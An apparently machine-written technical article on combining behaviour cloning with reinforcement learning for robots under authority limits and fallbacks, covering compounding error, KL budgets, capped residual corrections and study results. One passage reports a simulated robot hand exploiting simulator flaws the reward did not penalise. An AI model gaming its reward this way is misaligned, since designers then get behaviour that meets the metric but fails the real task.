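# Behaviour cloning before reinforcement learning in agents with limited authority and a fallback to a human or a default

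## Demonstrations, rewards, authority limits and fallbacks

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. It can be trained in two stages. In behaviour cloning, it learns to copy recorded demonstrations, usually a person's. In reinforcement learning, it then tries actions for itself and learns from a numerical reward. Designers who use such agents in robots, power grids or computer systems often set authority limits, which restrict what the agent may do. They also provide a fallback for when the agent's own action is unsuitable, such as a fixed default action like stopping, a trusted backup controller, or a person. Cloning, reward learning, limits and fallbacks have largely separate literatures, but a system that uses all four depends on how they affect one another.

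### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a small delivery robot has to drive along a marked lane for 100 steps. It can steer back from the grass verge on its left, but not from the ditch on its right.

The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's position. The actions are left, right, straight on and stop. A policy assigns each action a probability in each state. After every step the robot receives a reward, which is 0 if the step ends further along the lane and −1 otherwise. One run of 100 steps is an episode, its length is the horizon, and the sum of its rewards is the return. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that they count for less. For a run this short the factor can be 1. Reinforcement learning looks for the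 policy with the highest expected return.

Most of its methods estimate how good a state or an action is. The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

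If the demonstrator never leaves the lane, V is 0 throughout. If the robot swerves left once and then drives as the demonstrator would, it spends one step on the grass, so Q and the advantage are both −1. If it swerves right on the first step, it spends all 100 steps in the ditch, and the advantage is −100. The same swerve with ten steps left has an advantage of only −10.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, use these numbers directly. After the agent acts, the algorithm raises the log-probability of actions that turned out better than average for their state and lowers it for the rest. The robot therefore has to drive into the ditch to learn to avoid it this way.

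### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations are a way round that, and they suit skills that people have but cannot explain. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) gives the example of container crane operators, some of whom outperform both their colleagues and automated systems but can't say how. He credits the first demonstration of behavioural cloning to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie in 1990, on the task of balancing a pole. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people flying a simulated aircraft and turned the logs into decision trees that served as an autopilot. Morales and Sammut later combined behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*.

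The modern version is ordinary supervised learning. The data are pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), each a state and the action the demonstrator took in it, and training looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A policy scores −0.002 on that pair if it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.998, and −6.9 if the probability is 0.001. Training therefore heavily penalises ruling out anything the demonstrator did, and the policy it produces is the cloned policy.

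Cloning takes little compute and is safe to run, but the formula contains no reward, so it doesn't distinguish harmless errors from disastrous ones. If the demonstrator drove straight on, a clone that puts some probability on swerving left gets the same score as one that puts the same probability on swerving right, even if one error wastes a step and the other can ruin the whole run. Cloning and policy gradients both adjust the log-probabilities of actions. Cloning raises them for the demonstrator's actions, all with equal weight, while a policy gradient works on the agent's own actions and weights each by how well things went.

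### Compounding error

A clone that imitates well can still drive badly. Suppose that in the states the demonstrator visited, the clone picks a different action once in a thousand steps, an error rate ε of 0.001. If each error added one unit of loss and didn't affect later steps, a run of 100 steps would lose 0.1 units on average.

But errors do leave traces. An error puts the robot somewhere the demonstrator never was, the data hold no example of what to do there, and the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, had already seen this in the flight simulator, where a clone could fail entirely once it met a situation outside its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the observation into mathematics. Their result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction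 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, assumes a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. With J for the expected total cost and T for the horizon, it reads:

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

For the robot, T²ε is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times the loss without compounding.

The loss can grow with the square of the horizon because the robot can go wrong on any of T steps, and a single error can lose it up to T steps. If every error lands it in the ditch, the expected loss is about 4.9 over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight in the sense that, on some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues also cite a case from sequence prediction, in which a program trains with the correct previous output as its input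 and then has to run on its own outputs. With the same ε, their formula for this case gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 predictions.

A clone can't lose more than the whole episode's reward, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², where H is the horizon and ε is the error rate. With 100 steps, the two are equal at an error rate of 1%, so the worst-case bound provides no guarantee for a clone that agrees with its demonstrator 99% of the time.

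The loss looks smaller on the verge, because the robot can recover there. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, in which u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator drives from then on (the advantage with its sign reversed). The verge has u = 1, which brings the loss back down to 0.1, while the ditch has u = 100 and the loss is still 10. But ε in this bound is the error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches, and a demonstrator who never left the lane recorded nothing about how to get off the grass. The clone may therefore be stuck where any human driver would get out in one step. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") addresses this problem. The clone drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the clone visited, and those answers join the training data for the next version.

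*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. The analysis covers clones trained on the log-probability objective above and assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and the clone uses the same parameters at every step, the upper bound on the clone's loss for a given number of demonstrations grows only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward of an episode also has a fixed range, the bound doesn't grow at all. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not get worse as episodes became longer.

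The older inequality still holds, so a clone with a given ε can lose on the order of T²ε. Foster and colleagues improve the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to get a good clone. Their rate becomes quadratic again for policies that learn each time step separately and, unless some further condition holds, for demonstrators who act partly at random. Human demonstrators may well act this way, since Bain and Sammut found the pilots' logs full of spurious actions from inconsistency and inattention. I read the figure of 10 for the robot as a loss that a low error rate cannot rule out, not as a forecast.

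### Measuring the distance between two policies

Once reinforcement learning starts to change a cloned policy, designers need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For the agent's policy π and a base policy π₀ (a fixed policy for comparison, often the clone) it is, in a state s:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

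The KL divergence of the agent's policy from the base policy is an average over actions drawn from the agent's policy. For each action, we take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the agent's policy than under the base policy. The divergence is 0 when the policies agree, and infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

Suppose the clone goes straight with probability 0.998 and swerves left or right with probability 0.001 each. Further training then produces a policy that swerves left one time in ten and goes straight less often to make up for it. The KL divergence of the new policy from the clone is about 0.37. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.10, so the order matters. The divergences at the states the agent visits add up over an episode, and 100 such steps total about 37. A KL budget is a cap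 on that total.

Behaviour cloning maximises the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. Averaged over the recorded states, this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence with the demonstrator's policy as the first argument and the clone's as the second.

### From proposed to executed action

In a system with a limit and a fallback, the action that the policy selects and the action that happens may differ. A single decision goes roughly like this:

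1. The policy takes in the state and proposes an action, say a swerve to the right.
2. The limit checks the proposal. Depending on its kind, it lets the action through, alters it (a gentler turn) or refuses it.
3. The trigger determines whether a fallback takes over. It may be a rule such as a minimum distance from the ditch, a person's decision to step in, or the agent's own request for help.
4. The robot executes one action, which may come from the policy, the limit or the fallback. The next state and the reward depend on this action alone.
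5. The learner records something.

Real systems merge or reorder these steps, and a person can take control without waiting for any check. In the last step, which is easy to overlook, the learner could record any of several things. In the simplest form of DAgger, the robot carries out the clone's action, but the learner records the action the expert chose. Gammelli and colleagues describe another scheme, in which the agent estimates its confidence in each state. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the expert supplies an action, which the learner adds to its demonstrations.

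Recording actions carelessly does more harm in reinforcement learning, because it links actions to their consequences. Suppose the robot proposes to swerve right, the authority limit changes this to straight on, and the reward is 0. If the learner records that reward as the result of "right", it gains false evidence that swerving right into the ditch is harmless.

### Why combine them

The reasons for starting with demonstrations are largely practical. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a good reward function is hard to write, that an optimiser may exploit a flawed one, and that free exploration can be expensive or dangerous. Starting reinforcement learning from a clone's weights instead of random ones, known as a warm start, gives the agent a policy that already drives more or less sensibly. Reinforcement learning then gives the agent a way to tell serious errors from minor ones, practice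 in the states it reaches itself, and a chance to do better than the demonstrator, all of which cloning lacks.

The reward will still miss some important differences between outcomes. In the lane task, a stopped robot and a robot in the ditch both receive −1 per step, although only the one in the ditch needs a crane. A designer could add a large penalty for the ditch, but the agent would have to learn about it, perhaps by falling in. A limit that blocks right turns near the edge works from the first step, provided that the robot can locate the edge. When a limit blocks an action, the fallback determines what happens instead.

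Each of these arguments covers only one part, or at most two neighbouring parts, so they do not guarantee that all the parts will keep working together. Reinforcement learning may take the agent into states where the demonstrations offer no guidance. A fallback that always stops the robot at the edge also prevents it from ever experiencing the ditch, so its learned policy may remain as dangerous as before while the fallback hides the danger. These concerns follow from the definitions alone. Evidence is needed to show how far they hold in practice, and specifically whether each part still does its job when the others are present.

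## How a cloned policy starts reinforcement learning, and what training does to it

Reinforcement learning can use a cloned policy in three ways. The agent can start from the clone's weights (a warm start). Training can keep the cloning loss, so that each update also pulls the agent towards the demonstrated actions. Or the clone can stay frozen while a second policy learns, for instance by adding a correction, called a residual action, to the clone's output. Many systems combine these methods, so a good result doesn't by itself show which of them helped.

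### What a warm start gives

The most obvious benefit of cloning is that early actions are rarely absurd. If the delivery robot starts from random weights and chooses evenly among its four actions, it has a one in four chance of swerving right, into the ditch, on the first step. For the clone that goes straight with probability 0.998, the chance is one in a thousand. Cloning makes exploration less dangerous but not safe, because over 100 steps the clone still has a 9.5% chance of swerving right at least once.

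A warm start matters even more when reward is sparse, so that most steps and most episodes earn nothing. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if it drives straight for all 100 steps, and 0 otherwise. The clone succeeds in 82% of runs. A much worse clone, which goes straight only 95% of the time, succeeds about once in 170 runs. A policy that chooses evenly among the actions would need around 10⁶⁰ runs to succeed once. Until the first success, every advantage is zero, so the policy gradient is zero too.

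Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, found something similar in a simulated lunar lander. When they withheld all reward until the end of the episode, reinforcement learning from random weights made practically no progress for more than three million steps. Their agent, first trained on 20 human demonstrations, started at about the clone's level or above it.

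### When the clone is too narrow

An agent that learns from its own runs has to try an action to find out that it leads to reward, and cloning can stop it from trying some actions. When there are few enough states and actions to list, cloning sets the probability of each action in a state to its frequency in the data for that state. If the demonstrator takes some action in a given state one time in ten, and the data contain three visits to that state, there is a 73% chance that the action never appears there. The clone then gives it a probability of zero.

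Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that this can be fatal to later improvement. They construct tasks in which, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least an even chance that no policy confined to the clone's actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's return. More runs of the clone don't help, because the missing action never turns up in them. Their measure of the problem is a number γ such that, for every state and action,

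π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_demonstrator(a | s)

An agent with a given γ may need 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrator to find an action the demonstrator uses.

Adding a little random noise everywhere raises γ, but it also spoils the states where the clone was right. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead widen the clone according to how little data there is. If n is the number of recorded visits to a state, nₐ the number of times the demonstrator chose action a there, and A the number of possible actions, they calculate

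(nₐ + 1) / (n + A)

If the demonstrations visit a state twice and go straight on both times, the formula gives straight on a probability of 50% and each of the other three actions 17%. After 200 such visits, the probabilities are 98.5% and 0.5%. They mix a small share of this distribution into the clone and prove that the mixture keeps the clone's worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor. For robots with continuous actions, they train a set of predictors on resampled copies of the demonstrations. They then add random noise to the recorded actions, using the predictors' disagreement in each state to set its size, and clone the result.

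On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the widened clone succeeded 23.5% of the time before any reinforcement learning, compared with 22.2% for the ordinary one. Wagenmaker and colleagues then ran each clone 2,000 times, trained a value function on the results, and used it to pick the best of several actions sampled from the clone. Success rose to 63.4% with the widened clone and 36.3% with the ordinary one. A clone with noise of the same size in every state reached 47.6%. On a real robot arm with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, the ordinary clone went from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the widened one from 7 to 13. The widened clone also improved more here, but the sample is small.

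On a simulated lifting task, they used different clones to collect the data and to supply the actions for the final choice. Using the ordinary clone for both gave 68.1%. Using the widened clone only for the final choice gave 82.7%, and using it only for data collection gave 29.4%. So in that task the gain came from having more actions to choose from at the end, not from better exploration. This kind of selection doesn't change the clone's weights, so a result from a policy-gradient method that does change them is more relevant to a true warm start. That method needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success on a simulated peg task.

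Training a clone for longer or to a lower loss does not always prepare it better for reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which a lower loss before fine-tuning sometimes came with worse results afterwards, because the model had become overconfident. According to *From Prior to Pro* (2026), researchers have studied cloning much less as preparation for reinforcement learning than as imitation.

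### Why performance can fall at the switch

Even a good and varied clone often gets worse when reinforcement learning begins. Many of the algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the action value Q(s, a). Behaviour cloning trains only the actor, so reinforcement learning starts with a competent actor and a critic with random weights.

Suppose the robot's policy outputs a steering angle. Each update shifts the angle in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. If the critic is random, that direction is as likely to be towards a ditch as away from it, and the first updates damage a policy that steered well. The critic improves as it trains on the bad results, but by then the robot may be visiting states that no demonstration covers.

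A poor critic can make an agent fail even when training leaves the clone unchanged. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested Imitation Bootstrapped RL (IBRL), which freezes the clone and uses a critic to choose between the clone's action and a learning policy's. On a simulated task of moving a can, the clone alone succeeded 60% of the time. With a randomly initialised critic and no demonstrations in the training data, IBRL still had a 0% success rate after 550,000 steps. Dodeja and colleagues attribute this to the untrained critic overrating some arbitrary actions, which IBRL then chooses because it picks the action with the highest estimate.

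The critic can be trained on the demonstrations beforehand, but these cover few states and usually show only successes, so it doesn't learn to rate failures badly. Dodeja and colleagues tested Calibrated Q-Learning, a method meant to ease the switch from recorded data to live learning, on 50 demonstrations of inserting a peg. A clone trained on the same demonstrations had succeeded 70% of the time. Before any live learning, Calibrated Q-Learning succeeded 10% or 20% of the time, depending on whether it sampled its actions, and the sampling version committed four safety violations.

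Performance can also fall because reinforcement learning overwrites the cloned skill. Its updates change the weights that store the skill, and the reward objective does not depend on the demonstrations. An update that improves steering at the start of the lane may worsen it further along. The robot will relearn what it lost only if its own runs reach that part of the lane again and the worse steering earns less reward.

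### Keeping the cloning loss

Goecks and colleagues built their method, Cycle-of-Learning, around this problem. It is an old result by the field's standards, but its ablations, in which the researchers remove one component at a time, are still useful. The agent minimises a single sum throughout:

L = L_clone + L_actor + L_critic + a small penalty on large weights

L_clone is half the squared distance between the agent's action and the demonstrator's, L_actor is the negative of the critic's estimate, and L_critic measures how inconsistent the critic's estimates are with the observed rewards. For the first 20,000 updates, the agent trains only on demonstrations, which prepares the actor and critic together. After that, each batch is 25% demonstrations and 75% the agent's own experience.

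The results below are for the lunar lander with reward at every step. Goecks and colleagues scored the clone after training. The other results are averages over all of reinforcement learning in three runs, with standard errors.

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full Cycle-of-Learning | 261.8 ± 22.5 |
| Without pre-training | 253.2 ± 46.5 |
| Without the cloning loss in either phase | −105.7 ± 196.9 |
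| Cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57.4 ± 50.1 |
| The clone alone | −48.8 ± 27.7 |

Pre-training hardly affected the average. The agent without it started well below the clone and caught up after several hundred thousand steps. Dropping the cloning loss did far more harm than dropping pre-training. The agent without that loss did about as well as the full version at first, then got worse, collapsing several times. The agent that was simply cloned and then trained with reinforcement learning started below the clone and never did much better than it.

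The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cloning loss, because the plain sequence also has an untrained critic and samples data differently from the full method. Three runs are also few when the results vary this much. A cloning loss doesn't make up for a bad critic either. When Goecks and colleagues added another critic loss that is accurate only for data from the current policy, the average fell to −56.5 even though they kept the cloning loss.

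The mechanics of the loss can be worked out for a single state. If the critic's estimate rises with slope g as the action changes, and the cloning loss has weight λ, the two forces balance when

a = a_demonstrator + g/λ

With λ = 1 and a slope of 0.2, the agent settles 0.2 away from the demonstrated action. A random critic can no longer move it further and further from that action, as long as the critic's slopes are moderate. But the pull toward the demonstrated action is just as strong once the critic is right and the demonstrator was wrong, so a large λ limits how much reinforcement learning can improve the agent.

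A remedy is to let the weight depend on the state. The Q-filter, an established method, applies the cloning loss only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the agent's own. This is an all-or-nothing decision based on one estimate, which early in training may be mostly noise. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, train several critics and use the spread of their estimates. In one of their two versions the weight is the probability that the demonstrated action is really better:

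p = Φ( (Q_d − Q_π) / √(σ_d² + σ_π²) )

Q_d and Q_π are the critics' average estimates for the demonstrated action and the agent's action, σ_d and σ_π are the spreads of those estimates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Q_d is 0.5 higher than Q_π and both spreads are 1, the weight is 0.64. If both spreads are 0.1, the weight is almost 1. The Q-filter would give a weight of 1 in both cases.

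At the start, when the critics disagree widely, p is close to one half everywhere, so part of the pull towards the demonstrations remains until there is evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues report 92% success at stacking blocks, compared with 6.4% for an existing method after the same amount of interaction. Their agents don't start from a clone, so the result supports using the weighted loss without cloning first. That the loss also helps after a warm start is a reasonable guess.

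### Extracting values from the clone

Dodeja and colleagues get a critic out of the clone itself. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that demonstrators choose better actions exponentially more often, so that the clone's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α) for some constant α. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a)/α − log Z(s)

where Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over the clone's own actions turns Q into V and the left side into −H(s), where H(s) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the clone's choices are. That gives log Z(s) = V(s)/α + H(s), and substituting it back leaves

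Q(s, a) = V(s) + α · log π(a | s) + α · H(s)

The clone supplies the last two terms. V comes from running the clone, usually 100 times or fewer, and recording the returns. Dodeja and colleagues set α to 1.

The delivery robot example shows the problem with this assumption. The formula gives going straight a value of V + 0.01. It gives swerving left and swerving right the same value, V − 6.9, because the clone assigns them the same probability. Nothing computed from the clone's probabilities alone can recover the difference between the verge and the ditch. This result is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. Dodeja and colleagues tested clones that break the assumption on a simulated lifting task, and found that success dropped at first and recovered with live training.

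Q2RL then keeps two critics, both starting from the extracted values. One stays frozen and estimates the value of the clone's proposed action. The other keeps learning and estimates the value of a new policy's action. The system executes whichever action has the higher estimate, and the learner records that action and its reward. In effect, the clone is a backup policy that is used when its action has the higher estimate. A cloning loss with a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 also keeps the new policy close to the clone.

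On a real robot arm, the clones succeeded in 70% of 20 trials at inserting a peg, 20% at assembling a pipe and 35% at collecting parts from bins. After 1 to 2.5 hours of live training, Q2RL reached 100%, 75% and 70% on these tasks, with more objects in the bins than in the demonstrations. IBRL, this time with demonstrations in its training data, reached 95% on the peg and 0% on the other two tasks. It also pressed the peg hard enough to make the robot shut down twice, which never happened with Q2RL. These figures are for the best saved version of each agent, so they are somewhat too high.

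Q2RL doesn't always do best. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, it ended at 81% success, while IBRL with demonstrations ended at 94%. Dodeja and colleagues say the cloning loss sometimes keeps a policy from reaching perfect success, which may partly explain the gap.

In Dodeja and colleagues' ablation, starting the learning critic from the extracted values instead of random ones made little difference to final performance, as long as the system used two separate critics to choose between the two actions. Removing the separate critics hurt performance badly. The extracted values seem to matter mainly as a fixed reference for evaluating the clone's actions. They still use this initialisation because it keeps early behaviour closer to the clone's, which they consider safer on a real robot.

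### Where training ends

The same pattern, with an effect early in training and little at the end, appears in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed records without acting in the environment. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) trained policies for three simulated walking and running robots on four datasets each, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The twelve scores added up to 826.2 ± 33.8 with a cloned start and 812.4 ± 47.8 with a random start. The cloned start's lead came from two datasets for the same walking robot, and the random start scored slightly higher on the other ten combined. For a set of maze tasks, they started from random weights and used random actions in the simulated runs because that combination did better.

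Warm starts can still be useful despite this result. The ablation leaves out most of their purpose, because offline training has no early crashes to avoid and no first reward to find. It does show how far training can move a policy from its starting point. Plain cloning scored 300.8 on the same twelve datasets, and after about two million updates the two starting points led to nearly the same result.

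That is what the form of the updates would suggest. If θ stands for the agent's weights, η for the step size and g for the direction of improvement, training repeats

θ_new = θ_old + η · g(θ_old)

and the clone appears only as the first θ. The start can decide which of several good solutions the agent finds, and it can slow some changes down. In a simple policy-gradient learner the push on an action is proportional to how often the agent already takes it, so an action with a probability of one in a thousand grows slowly at first. If the reward favours it consistently, it can still end up near certainty. The KL divergence from the clone is zero before the first update and has no ceiling afterwards.

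In experiments by Dodeja and colleagues, a comparison method called WSRL started from a policy trained on demonstrations by offline reinforcement learning rather than cloning. It learned to open a simulated door with 100% success, against 87% for Q2RL. In the videos, the simulated hand was exploiting flaws in the simulator, using movements that the reward didn't penalise but that wouldn't work in the real world.

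Retaining the cloning loss makes such drift less likely but doesn't bound it. The distance g/λ depends on the critic's slope, which the designer doesn't control, and a loss computed only on recorded demonstrations directly affects the policy only in the states they contain. If a designer sets the robot's authority limits by watching the clone drive, those limits may therefore not suit the policy that training produces. To guarantee that the agent stays within some range, the system has to check or cap the executed action, or hold the policy to an explicit KL budget.

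## Limits on what the agent may do

An authority limit can restrict when the agent acts, which actions it can take, how large its corrections are, or how often it intervenes. If separate code checks every executed action, the limit holds even when the policy is badly wrong, whereas a limit checked by the agent's own networks is only as reliable as those networks.

### Four kinds of limit

A gate limits when the agent acts. The agent may act in some states, and in the others a base policy or a fallback acts instead. For example, the delivery robot's agent might be allowed to steer on the open lane but not within a metre of the ditch.

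An action mask limits which actions an agent can take by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescaling the others so that they add up to 1. Adding a mask only after training can have odd results. Suppose a policy trained without a mask turns right 90% of the time in some state, turns left 8% and goes straight 2%. Masking "right" raises "left" to 80%, although training may never have properly compared turning left with going straight. If the mask had been in place during training, the agent would have had to compare them.

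A limit on size caps the difference between the executed action and the base policy's action. A limit on frequency is a budget, for instance three interventions per episode, after which the base policy acts alone. The agent then has to weigh each intervention against later uses. Let V_b(s) be the best expected return from state s with b interventions left. If intervening gives reward r₁ and leads to s₁, while holding back gives r₀ and leads to s₀, the agent should intervene when

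r₁ + V_{b−1}(s₁) > r₀ + V_b(s₀)

Whether the agent should intervene now depends on b, the number of interventions it has left, so it has to observe b. If the demonstrators had no limit on interventions, their demonstrations contain no examples of saving one for later.

| Limit on | What enforces it | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent acts | A fixed rule, or a learned estimate of uncertainty or value | Training only in some methods, both phases in others |
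| Which actions exist | Code between the policy and the robot | Both, if the designer installs it before training |
| Size of correction | The formula that adds the correction to the base action | Both, if the same formula runs after training |
| How often it intervenes | A counter outside the policy | Both, if the counter also runs in training |

A limit that applies only during training can make learning easier, but it doesn't restrain the agent afterwards. If the limit applies only in use, the agent has never practised acting under it.

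### A capped correction to a frozen clone

Size limits have the most experimental work behind them, under the name of residual reinforcement learning, in which a small second network learns the residual action for a frozen clone. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, use the formula

a_executed = a_clone + α · tanh(u)

Here u is the second network's raw output, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each component of the executed action therefore stays within α of the clone's, whatever the network learns. The cap is built into the formula, so it applies both in training and in use.

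Freezing the clone also protects it from damage by an untrained critic. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a random critic to fine-tune a clone that could stack cubes. After 100 updates the clone placed cubes poorly, and after 200 it struggled even to pick one up.

The critic should value the executed action, not the correction alone. Many clones choose at random among several reasonable actions, so the same 3 mm correction to the left can fix one choice and ruin another. For a discount factor γ and next state s′, the critic learns to match

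r + γ · Q(s′, a′_clone + a′_correction)

and the second network learns corrections that raise Q(s, a_clone + a_correction). Yuan and colleagues also tried giving the critic the correction alone, or the two parts separately, and the sum worked best.

Even when corrections are capped, making random ones at every step can ruin a precise task and, when reward is sparse, leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues therefore add the correction with probability ε and otherwise execute the clone's action unchanged. They raise ε steadily from 0 to 1 over 30,000 to 8 million steps, depending on the task. When ε rose too quickly, learning could fail completely. This schedule restricts the agent only during training.

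### Choosing the cap

Suppose a robot has to put a peg into a hole, and each action is an absolute target position for its gripper. The peg goes in only if the gripper is within 0.2 mm of the right place in each direction. The clone always aims 6 mm too far to the right.

With a cap of 5 mm in each direction, the gripper stays at least 1 mm off, so training cannot get the peg in. A 10 mm cap is enough, but it expands the square of permitted corrections in the plane from 10 by 10 mm to 20 by 20 mm, four times the area. If the agent picked corrections uniformly at random from the larger square, one in 2,500 would succeed, compared with about one in 1,200 with a 7 mm cap.

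Doubling the cap makes the space of possible corrections eight times larger when each action has three numbers, and more than 500 million times larger for a robot whose actions each have 29. Real agents start with small corrections and follow the critic, so the exploration they need grows by less than these factors.

A cap only just above the necessary size would also let the agent reach the hole, but the agent would learn to do so slowly because tanh flattens out near its limits. At a correction of 6 mm, a small change in u moves the gripper about 32 times as far under a 10 mm cap as under a 6.1 mm cap.

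Yuan and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulation. Too small a cap could lower final performance, and too large a cap slowed learning. Within each task, a range of caps led to similar final success: 0.1 to 0.5 for pushing a chair and 0.03 to 0.1 for stacking cubes, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1.

The cap on the agent's correction is usually close to the size of the demonstrated actions. For example, if the clone commands a movement of 0.2 and the cap is 0.3, the agent can stop the movement or reverse it. Such a cap may keep learning stable, but it is a weak safety limit.

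### What the corrections achieve

Policy Decorator reports results on eight simulated tasks. One set of clones had success rates ranging from 15% (inserting a peg) to 78% (opening a door). When the agents had exact object positions, the corrections raised success to close to 100% on every task. Corrections without the cap and the gradual schedule did poorly with the same clones.

*From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) tested the ResiP method on simulated assembly tasks, starting from policies each cloned from 50 demonstrations. The figures are success rates over 1,024 runs of the best saved version. In the harder setting, parts started up to 5 cm from their usual places along each axis, rather than 1.5 cm.

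| Task | Clone | ResiP | Clone, harder setting | ResiP, harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a table leg | 54% | 98% | 26% | 76% |
| Assemble a round table | 12% | 94% | 4% | 77% |
| Assemble a lamp | 7% | 97% | 2% | 70% |
| Hang up a mug | 26% | 88% | – | – |
| Insert a peg | 5% | 99% | – | – |
| Insert a part with two arms | 33% | 93% | – | – |

ResiP multiplies the correction by 0.1, which makes large corrections unlikely. They remain possible because the correction comes from a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so ResiP is not strictly an example of a capped residual.

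Local corrections can't fix some of the failures in the harder setting. In a sample of round-table runs examined by Ankile and colleagues, imprecise handling of the table leg accounted for 40% of the clone's failures and none of ResiP's. A larger share of ResiP's failures came from parts that the clone couldn't reach.

Some of ResiP's advantage comes from correcting the clone's actions at every step based on the current state, since the clone alone commits to eight actions at a time. When Ankile and colleagues made the corrections in blocks as well, success on the table-leg task levelled off at 92% instead of 98%. This is still far above the clone's 54%, so most of the gain on this task doesn't depend on the faster response.

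In ResiP's real-robot trials, the robot ran a single cloned network with no separate correction. ResiP's correction network relied on exact object positions, which the simulator supplies but a camera doesn't. Ankile and colleagues therefore recorded ResiP's successful runs, rendered them as camera images, and trained a new clone on these together with real demonstrations. Even if ResiP had capped its corrections, the cap would not have applied to the new clone. With 40 real demonstrations, the new clone attached the table leg in 11 of 20 trials, against 5 of 20 for a clone of the real demonstrations alone. With 10 real demonstrations, the new clone succeeded 3 times and the other clone twice.

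*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from a team with the same lead author, describes ResFiT, a method used to train corrections directly on a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. It first adds random noise to the clone's actions and stores the results, then learns from batches that are half demonstrations and half the robot's own experience. Because it reuses old experience, ResFiT needed about 200,000 steps on a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, compared with 40 million for residual training with the type of algorithm ResiP uses.

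On the real robot, the cloned policy picked up a woolly ball and put it in a box 14% of the time. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot time, ResFiT reached 64%. Success at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes. The evaluators compared the two policies from matching starting positions without knowing which was which. A person still had to reset the scene and mark successes.

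Ankile and colleagues describe the clone in the ResFiT experiments as an implicit safety constraint, because policies trained without it became faster and more aggressive. That constraint is useful, but the humanoid also had limits that don't depend on the clone, set by force sensors in its wrists and a check for collisions between parts of its own body. These limits are closer to what a designer would want from an authority limit.

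### Corrections only in some states

A clone that is right in most states needs no correction there. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, add the correction only where the clone seems unsure. They measure this by the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated one, or by the disagreement among several clones. If the uncertainty is below a threshold τ, the clone acts alone. The threshold shrinks during training:

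τ = U · exp(−step / d)

The threshold τ starts at U, and d sets how slowly it falls. With one type of clone, this method outperformed Policy Decorator and the other methods tested on simulated tasks of lifting a block, moving a can and placing a nut. With another type, it led on the can task and a set of kitchen tasks and was comparable on the nut task. Policies also transferred from simulation to a real robot without retraining. But the gate directs exploration and doesn't limit the agent's authority in use, because τ ends at zero and the finished agent can correct the clone everywhere.

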